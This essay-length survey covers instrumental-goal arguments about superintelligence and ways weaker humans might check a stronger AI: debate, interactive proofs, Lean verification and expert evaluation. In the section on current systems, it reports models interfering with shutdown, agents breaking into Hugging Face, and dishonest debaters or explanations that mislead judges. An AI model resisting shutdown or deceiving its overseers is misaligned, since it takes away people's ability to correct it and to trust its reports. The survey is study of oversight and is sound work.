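An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with whatever else the agent wants. A client may not know whether his accountant is saving for a boat or a divorce, but he can predict that she will want to keep her licence. Bostrom's argument about superintelligences is similar:

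1. A superintelligence has some final goal and chooses the actions that it expects to serve it best.
2. For a wide range of final goals, the same few things make success more likely. These include staying in existence, keeping the same goal, gaining resources, and improving one's own thinking and technology.
3. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise this.
4. So a superintelligence will probably pursue these things, even if nobody knows its final goal.

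Bostrom thought this method becomes more useful as an agent becomes more intelligent, while predicting its particular moves becomes harder. He also allowed for exceptions. A machine might have a goal that its own destruction would achieve, or might care about itself in a way that made it unwilling to copy or change itself. Pursuing an instrumental goal also has drawbacks. Few burglars break into police stations, for example, even though they could use what is inside. Bostrom also stressed that we can't use the argument to predict how a superintelligence would get what it needed.

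Critics dispute the claim about a "wide range" of goals more than any other step in the argument. Survival is useful for some goals and not for others, so evaluating the claim requires a way to count goals of each kind. Alexander Turner and colleagues provided one in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They represent the world as a finite set of states and a goal as a set of numbers, called rewards, one for each state. An agent moves from state to state and tries to collect as much reward as possible.

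Suppose a machine can either let its owner shut it down, which leaves it in the state "off" for good, or stay on and choose one of three other states to remain in. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, to the four states. In six of these assignments, "off" gets the highest reward, so the machine does best by letting its owner shut it down. In the other 18, a machine that maximizes its long-run reward will stay on.

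They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent that starts there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V*(*s*) − R(*s*))

R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The first factor turns the total into an average per step. If each reward in the example is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and γ is close to 1, the power of "off" is 1/2, and the power of a state from which the machine can reach any of the other three is 3/4. With *n* states to choose from, the power is *n*/(*n* + 1).

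Turner and colleagues proved that something similar happens whenever one action leaves open a copy of every possibility that another action does, plus more. For at least half of the ways to shuffle the rewards among states, an agent does at least as well by keeping the larger set of possibilities. The result depends on the strong assumptions that the agent chooses perfectly in a finite world whose state it can always see, and that rewards depend only on which states it reaches. Nobody knows how to build such an agent for the real world, and real goals aren't chosen by shuffling rewards.

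Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of perfect choice a year later, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They showed that the tendency to seek power remains in agents that decide in various imperfect ways, provided that changing some setting can point them at different results. This makes the argument more relevant to machines that people could build. But it still relies on counting possible goals and doesn't show which ones training is likely to produce.

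### Gallow's objection

In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked how much of the argument holds if a superintelligence's goals are picked at random. He found that such an agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, or give it more choices later. He found no tendency towards self-preservation, self-improvement or gaining resources as such. An agent with random desires is as likely to prefer a world where it has less money as one where it has more.

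The tendency to avoid chance can be quite small. Suppose an agent can choose between two certain outcomes and a coin toss that leads to one of two others. If the strengths of its desires follow a bell curve, it will choose the coin toss about 30 per cent of the time and each certain outcome about 35 per cent. The toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, and an average is less likely than a single outcome to be extremely good, so the toss is less often the best option. A forecaster who knew this would do only slightly better than by guessing at random. Gallow concluded that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

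Defenders can answer that Gallow's remaining tendency, towards having more choices later, covers much of what people fear. Money, computers and staying switched on are useful mostly because of the choices they allow. The tendency can also be strong. In the example of the machine and its owner, if staying on gave the machine a thousand states to choose from, only one random goal in 1,001 would favour shutdown.

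In "Will artificial agents pursue power by default?" (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But he warns that it may not predict much, because people often can't say which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a general with a large army and an inventor with a valuable secret each have powers the other lacks. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since that would include every lesser kind. So if Tarsney is right, the prediction may be more reliable for a vastly more capable mind than for one only slightly ahead of us.

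Random goals are also a poor model of the goals people would try to give a machine. A company that builds a machine to do a job will reject any version that prefers to be off, because that version does no work. The remaining versions are more likely than a random agent to want things that require them to keep running. But the company might also reject versions that resist shutdown. Both kinds of selection matter more than the proportion of all possible goals that favour survival, and neither follows from mathematics alone.

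### What AI systems have shown so far

Experimenters have looked for instrumental goals in existing AI systems. In 2025, the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that models stopped interfering once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. They thought the models had been confused about which instruction mattered more. Palisade later reported that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered even after explicit instructions not to.

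The agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 also acted roughly as the argument predicts, because access to other people's computers is useful for many tasks.

These cases show that an AI system can remove an obstacle to its task without being asked to. But they are weak evidence about minds far more capable than ours. The models learned from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that resist being shut down, so they may be imitating what they have read. Small changes in wording also changed their behaviour a lot, so it is doubtful that they had the stable goals Bostrom assumes. And everything they did to avoid shutdown was something a programmer could think of. A far more capable machine might find some way to make the off switch irrelevant, and so have no reason to touch it.

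### Humans who work for ants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives the strongest reason to doubt predictions from goals. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he argues that a superintelligence would probably have options that people couldn't have imagined, and that our concepts would fit those options badly. He can't give an example, because any option he could describe would be one a human had thought of. So he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes short memoirs in the humans' voices.

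In one memoir, the humans spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants. When ants start dying of a disease, the humans carry on with these tasks, because the ants didn't know about infection and so never asked for help with it. In another, the ants have made humans feel deeply satisfied when they kill anteaters near a colony. The humans therefore breed anteaters on farms that cover a large part of the land. They drop the anteaters beside the colonies and kill them at once, though some eat many ants first.

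In other memoirs, the ants allow only actions they can recognise, so humans who have identified a deadly fungus may lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop a medicine. Elsewhere, humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants, who stay on Earth because nobody may alter the sacred Ant Hill. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand physics. It has decided to send some of them travelling at close to the speed of light.

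Conitzer is writing about how to instruct a superintelligence, but the anteater farms are just as much a problem for forecasters. If the ants had known exactly what the humans wanted, they could have correctly predicted that humans would kill a great many anteaters. That prediction would have been useless to them, because they would naturally have inferred that there would soon be fewer anteaters and been badly wrong. Someone who predicts that a superintelligence will make people happy, because its designers gave it that goal, could be right in the same unhelpful way.

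The same difficulty affects Bostrom's tracks, whose end states might surprise us as much as the farms would surprise the ants. It also affects any attempt to show that a plan is safe by listing everything a superintelligence might do and blocking each item. An ant that listed every way for a human to cross a stream would include bridges and leaves but leave out aeroplanes.

Predictions from physical limits are much more reliable. The ants on the spaceship travel at close to the speed of light, but human cleverness can't get them past it. An ant that knew this law could predict this without knowing any spaceship designs. Unlike ants, we know some laws of physics, though we may have them wrong, a risk Clemmensen raised.

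Predictions based on instrumental goals also hold, but only in general terms. Humans who farm anteaters and humans who protect the sacred hill both need more and more space, although their goals are quite different. An ant could have predicted that humans would take up more room whatever they wanted. But it would probably have expected them to compete for sugar and leaves, and would never have thought of uranium or a good site for a car park. Similarly, people may correctly predict that a superintelligence would gather resources but be wrong about what it would treat as a resource.

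Hal Finney's more hopeful argument from insects, which Finney and colleagues preserve, doesn't really conflict with Conitzer's. Finney was thinking of behaviour that insects can already recognise, such as the approach of something large, while Conitzer is concerned with options outside their experience, where their past success in predicting people doesn't help.

Conitzer admits that the comparison is imperfect because humans and ants both evolved, whereas people would design a superintelligence. He also doesn't claim to have covered every possible arrangement. He doubts that enough help would always let us follow AI, partly because humans appeared so recently that it would be surprising if they were already near the limit, and partly because physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century.

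He thinks many researchers who say they are working on superintelligence have something more modest in mind, perhaps a machine that is far better than people at engineering but no better at understanding the world in general. Such a machine could still be extremely dangerous, but people would have a much better chance of predicting what it would do, because they could understand most of its options once somebody had pointed them out.

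## Checking and learning from a mind that knows more

People who could never have thought of a superintelligence's options may still be able to check what it tells them, as the client can check his accountant's sums. Checking is often much easier than finding. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

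Finding the two factors reportedly took him the Sundays of three years, but anyone with a pencil can check them in an hour. The difference in effort grows with the size of the number. In 2020 a team split a 250-digit number into its two prime factors, using about as much computing as one processor core could do in 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply the factors back together in far less than a second. The check works equally well whether the factors came from a mathematician, a superintelligence or a lucky guess, but the person checking learns nothing about how they were found.

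Computer scientists call evidence like this a certificate. Many claims have no known short certificate. Someone who claims that White can force a win from a chess position has to show an answer to every possible defence. If Black has 30 legal replies at each of ten turns, there are 30¹⁰ (about 6 × 10¹⁴) lines of play, too many for anyone to read. But a checker who can ask questions may not have to read them all.

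### Two balls and a coin

In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a far stronger prover and becomes justifiably confident of the prover's claim without having to trust the prover. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 1985, and they often explain it with two balls. A colour-blind man has two balls that look exactly alike to him. A friend tells him that one is red and the other green, and he suspects that she is teasing him. He tests her like this:

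1. He holds up one ball in each hand so that she can see them.
2. He puts both balls behind his back and secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he swaps them, and if it lands tails, he doesn't.
3. He holds them up again and asks her whether he swapped them.
4. He repeats this until he has done it 20 times.

If she can see a difference, she will be right every time. If the balls are alike, she can only guess, with an even chance of being right in each round. A bluffer's chance of passing all 20 rounds is therefore (1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576, or about one in a million.

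The man learns that the balls differ and that his friend can see the difference. He doesn't learn what red looks like or which ball is red. He can't even be sure the difference is colour, because she might be looking at a scratch. The test also depends on his keeping the coin toss secret, so a mirror behind him would ruin it.

Still, he now has excellent grounds for believing in a difference he will never see. In the same way, people could become confident that a superintelligence had noticed a real difference between two drugs or two metals, even if no human could perceive it or form a concept of it. The man couldn't judge whether the balls differed in colour, so he substituted a question he could judge, whether he had just swapped them. Nobody has a general method for finding such substitute questions.

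### Adding up more cases than anyone could list

Mathematicians know exactly which formally stated questions the method can settle. The main result, which Adi Shamir proved in 1990, is that two sets of questions, called IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions whose answers a prover with unlimited computing power can demonstrate to a sceptical checker who has random numbers and a modest amount of computing time. PSPACE is the set of questions that a computer can settle with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. "Modest" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

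One such question is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Working out the answer might take longer than the age of the universe. But a being that had worked it out could convince a checker who has only an ordinary computer that the answer is correct.

Shamir built on a method that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had just found for catching lies about sums with enormous numbers of terms. Take the expression x + 2xy + 3y, and add up its values when x and y are each 0 or 1. There are four cases, and the total is 0 + 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. With 100 unknowns there would be 2¹⁰⁰ cases, far too many to add up. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the four cases add up to 12.

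1. The checker asks her for the total as a formula in x, with the two values of y already added together. The true formula is 4x + 3, which gives 3 and 7 when x is 0 and 1. She can't send that, because 3 + 7 isn't 12, so she sends 4x + 4, which gives 4 and 8.
2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 5. The true formula gives 23 and hers gives 24, so she now has to defend 24.
3. He sets x to 5 and asks for the expression as a formula in y. The true one is 13y + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 23. She needs 24, so she sends 14y + 5.
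4. He picks a random value for y, say 2. Her formula gives 33. He puts both numbers into the original expression himself, gets 31, and knows that she lied.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so she escapes in a given round only if the checker picks the point where her line crosses the true one. If he chooses from a million numbers each time, her chance of escaping is at most about two in a million. With 100 unknowns, he would need only 100 rounds instead of 2¹⁰⁰ additions.

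These guarantees require that the prover not know the checker's random numbers in advance and that the checker follow the procedure exactly. Someone also has to express the question in symbols, which nobody can do for "will this plan harm anyone?" The theorem also assumes the prover has unlimited computing power. A real superintelligence might find the right answer by a shortcut but be unable to do the much larger calculation needed to prove it.

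### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes a method for questions that people can only ask in ordinary language. Two strong AI systems argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, usually a person. Because each system is trying to win, it has a reason to point out the other's lies.

In the chess example, one debater would play White and the other Black, so the judge would see one line of play instead of 6 × 10¹⁴. If both debaters choose the best moves, White wins that line only if White had a forced win. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with modest computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, whereas a judge who only reads one expert's written argument can settle only questions whose answers have short proofs the judge can check.

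A client with two rival accountants could use the same method. If one accountant claims a deduction that the tax code forbids, the other can show the client the paragraph that forbids it, so the client doesn't have to read the whole code.

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on subjects where the judges already have strong opinions. They asked people to judge factual claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Some heard two AI systems argue opposite sides, and others consulted a single AI adviser. Debate improved their accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points more than the single adviser did. People were right 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 78.5 per cent for AI judges playing particular kinds of people and 59.8 per cent for AI judges without such a role.

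*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens as the gap between judge and debater grows. The researchers had weaker AI systems oversee stronger opponents in four games and measured strength on an Elo scale, as in chess. They estimated that an overseer 400 points weaker than its opponent would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in debate, but only 9 to 14 per cent of the time in the other three games, which included finding a fault hidden in computer code. They also expected success to fall as both systems became stronger. A superintelligence might be much more than 400 points above its human judges.

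The earlier experiments were more encouraging, although they compared debate with different alternatives:

| Experiment | Judge's task | Alternative | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | A program identifies a handwritten digit from 6 pixels | 59.4% with random pixels | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People answer questions about a story they can't read | 74% with one adviser | 84% |
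| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | AI models do the same | 48% with no help | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People do the same | 60% with no help | 88% |

In the experiments with stories, the debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judges could not read it. The judges would have understood the story if they had been given it, so they lacked information rather than ability. Google DeepMind researchers (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped weaker AI judges in tasks like these. When debaters and judges had the same information, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. These results only weakly support using debate to supervise a superintelligence, whose advantage would be largely in ability.

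Dishonest debaters can also exploit long arguments. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described debates about physics in which one side built an argument with many steps, at least one of them wrong, and the other side couldn't find the mistake. The honest debater could truthfully say only that there was an error somewhere, which is also what a dishonest debater would say about a sound argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate in which one system breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without vastly more computing, but only if tiny errors in those estimates don't change the conclusion.

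### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians can check a long proof without a debate if someone writes it in Lean. Lean is a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor who knows nothing about a company's business but can tell whether its accounts balance.

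Thomas Hales's experience had shown why a computer proof checker was necessary. In 1998 he and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that equal spheres cannot be packed more tightly than in the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and would say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was right. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which he and his colleagues finished in 2014.

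AI has since produced far more mathematics than referees can read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs, so readers could compare how results with and without them fared.

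OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats the company's claim that its own audit found the problems. An error can spread quickly through a large collection of results that rely on one another.

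Manuscripts without Lean proofs have to wait for expert readers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 in his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought only seven of them notable, and only one had a Lean proof. In late November, Infobae reported that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee hadn't been able to understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some without Lean proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Months earlier, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI had presented its model's attempts at ten research problems and written that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

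A much longer proof won acceptance far more quickly because it came in Lean. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of code. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 24 years to get through it. The next day, the people who develop Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, declared that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

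1. The hypothesis already stood in Mathlib, and experts had examined its wording carefully.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several checking programs, some by outsiders and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Using several programs matters because Lean's kernel has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checking programs also come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false result. The volunteers ran all the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original contained malicious code. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein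 of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

Mathematicians are in much the same position as the colour-blind man. They have excellent grounds for believing that the hypothesis is true, but they don't know why. Even Alpöge can't fully explain the proof, and he warned that his summary of Claude's contributions "might make zero sense". Most experts had already believed the hypothesis and wanted a proof for the new ideas it might contain. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that the work on the hypothesis could now begin. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes the dispute.

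Lean can confirm that the code proves a statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the one people care about. That was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because other people had written the statement down long before. It was harder for the proof OpenAI published in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the result seems to qualify for a million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team then found that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. A mathematician who studied the paper to learn why the result was true would therefore be studying the wrong argument.

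Checking a proof also requires access to it. In October OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use to describe particles. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Until they release it, no one else can check the company's claim.

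### Choosing between experts

Most questions people would ask a superintelligence have answers that can't be formally proved. Nobody can write "this drug is safe for children" in Lean, a language for formal proofs. If two advisers disagree about whether the drug is safe, and both know far more than the person listening, that person has to decide which one to trust.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001). He called the listener a novice and asked what evidence a novice could use without becoming an expert. Goldman found five kinds:

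- the arguments the experts give, including how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who assess experts think of them, which includes their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their past record

A novice usually can't judge two experts' arguments directly, but he may notice that one answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. This is weak evidence, because a fluent speaker can sound convincing even when wrong, and a superintelligence would presumably be very fluent.

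Goldman warned against simply counting the experts who agree. Suppose two experts are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the novice starts with no opinion. If one expert says yes, the odds that yes is correct are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. If the other reaches the same answer independently, the odds rise to 0.8² ÷ 0.2², or 16 to 1. If the second merely repeats the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Agreement among a thousand copies of one AI system would similarly add little evidence, and even systems from different companies may share mistakes they learned from the same texts.

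Goldman thought an expert's past record was often the best evidence of whether to trust them. A novice can't follow the calculations behind an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, but he can check whether the sky goes dark at the stated time. An expert who has been right about many eclipses deserves some trust about matters the novice can't observe. A past record is less useful when the effects of advice take decades to appear, or when an adviser has a reason to be honest about small matters so that people will believe it about a large one.

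Researchers have used chess to test whether a weaker judge can at least rank stronger players by their moves. In *Computer Analysis of World Chess Champions* (2006), Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the program Crafty to analyze moves from world championship matches. They measured how much worse Crafty rated each move than the one it would have played. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the smallest average error.

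Critics objected that Crafty searched only 12 half-moves ahead and was weaker than many of the players it was judging. They said it would count a champion's best moves as mistakes when he saw further than the program. Guid, Bratko and Aritz Pérez replied that the ranking changed little when Crafty searched fewer moves ahead and so played worse. They also argued that a judge can make many mistakes and still rank players correctly.

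A small calculation makes their argument clearer. Imagine positions with only two possible moves. Player A finds the better one 90 per cent of the time, player B 80 per cent, and the judging program 70 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. A agrees with the program when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

For B, the figure is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The program is worse than both players but ranks them correctly, though it takes more than a thousand positions to tell 66 per cent from 62 with much confidence.

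The ranking can fail if a player's mistakes are related to the program's. If B goes wrong only in positions where the program also goes wrong, B agrees with it 90 per cent of the time and comes out far ahead of A. A program that gives high scores to quiet positions may likewise favour a player who prefers them. Capablanca's famously simple style also gave him fewer chances to go wrong. Guid and Bratko tried to correct for this by estimating how difficult each position was.

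People who judge AI systems run the same risk. They will tend to prefer the system that makes the same mistakes they do, and they will find this hard to notice because they are wrong in those cases too. If people also train the systems on these verdicts, the systems may learn their judges' mistakes.

### What the grandmasters learned

After checking an answer, people can use it but may not understand it. In chess, people have also tried to learn from a superhuman system. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game entirely by playing against itself, so its ideas didn't come from human players. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people could learn (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in PNAS in 2025).

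Researchers searched the numbers inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns associated with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it was rare in human play and if positions illustrating it helped a weaker version of the network choose better moves. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve some of these positions, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

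This is direct evidence that people can learn something new from a mind that far surpasses them in one field. But only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. The method also selected ideas that a weaker player could learn, so it doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge grandmasters couldn't learn.

The grandmasters also had a great advantage because they had spent their lives on chess and already had words for almost everything on the board. A beginner studying the same positions would probably have learned nothing. AlphaZero differs from the grandmasters mainly in how well it judges positions, and its knowledge is limited to board games. A superintelligence might have to teach people about subjects that no human has even begun to learn.

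### Explanations that are too long to follow

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that some of a superintelligence's decisions will always be unexplainable, meaning that no explanation of such a decision is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He calls a decision incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it.

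His example is a bank whose AI system decides on mortgages by weighing 100 facts about each applicant. If the system lists all 100 facts and every weight in its network, the applicant learns nothing useful. If it mentions only the two most important facts, the explanation is inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted and might have changed the decision. A system could make only decisions that are easy to explain, but it would sometimes have to pass over a better one.

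He is right that accuracy and simplicity often conflict, but people seldom need complete accuracy. The applicant mostly wants to know what would have got him the loan. If the bank tells him he needed another £4,000 of income, he can ask it to rerun the system with that figure. The explanation omits nearly everything about how the system works, but he can check it and act on it.

Yampolskiy compares an ideal explanation to a proof. A chess program can justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves, but he points out that such proofs can be too long for anyone to survey. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is now an extreme example, but it also partly resolves his concern, since people can verify a proof they can't survey. An explanation may likewise give people good reason to accept a decision they don't understand.

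Yampolskiy also predicts a barrier at concepts that would require an IQ above about 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. This argument is weak because an IQ score compares a person with others of the same age, and nobody can measure the IQ that a concept requires. His comparison with a five-year-old who asks where babies come from is better. Adults usually give the child a simplified answer or a story about a stork. A superintelligence could do either, and people might not be able to tell which they had received. Yampolskiy worries that it could tailor a false explanation to each listener's weaknesses, and he is surprised that some researchers want AI systems to aim competing explanations at people, as in a debate.

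### Ranking new cases

A listener can easily think he has understood an explanation when he hasn't. One proposed test checks for understanding without having to define it. After a superintelligence explains its goals, it describes several possible futures that the explanation didn't mention, and the listener ranks them in the order he thinks it would prefer. If he ranks them more accurately than he could have before the explanation, he has learned something about its goals.

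The score can be a simple count. With *n* futures there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If *C* is the number of pairs the listener puts in the right order and *D* the number he gets wrong, then

score = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and guessing averages 0. Suppose a listener ranks five futures, which form ten pairs. If the listener gets six pairs right before the explanation and nine afterwards, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Of the 120 possible orders, five get at least nine pairs right, so a guesser would do that well about 4 per cent of the time. With ten futures there would be 45 pairs, and luck would matter much less. The grandmasters took a similar test when they looked for AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

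Those who think human understanding has fixed limits will doubt that the test could begin. A superintelligence's goals might depend on ideas that no human language can express, in which case it couldn't write the descriptions. A person explaining ethics to a chimpanzee would have the same trouble, since the nearest thing the chimpanzee knows may be grooming. One reply is that the words used for the goals don't matter, as long as the listener's choices come closer to the superintelligence's. More capable minds also seem better at explaining themselves. People can teach a dog some of what they want from it, but a fish can't teach an amoeba anything. A superintelligence might be a far better teacher than any human, but nobody knows whether that would make up for how much more it would have to explain.

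The test also depends on the superintelligence's honesty. If it supplies both the explanation and the correct ranking, it can invent goals and then rank the futures to match. People would have to compare the ranking with what it chose when something was at stake. Someone else should also pick the futures, since the superintelligence could leave out any that would alarm the listener. Even an honest test covers only futures that somebody thought to include. Conitzer's ants might have ranked a hundred futures with more or fewer anteaters exactly as their humans would without ever thinking to ask about a farm.
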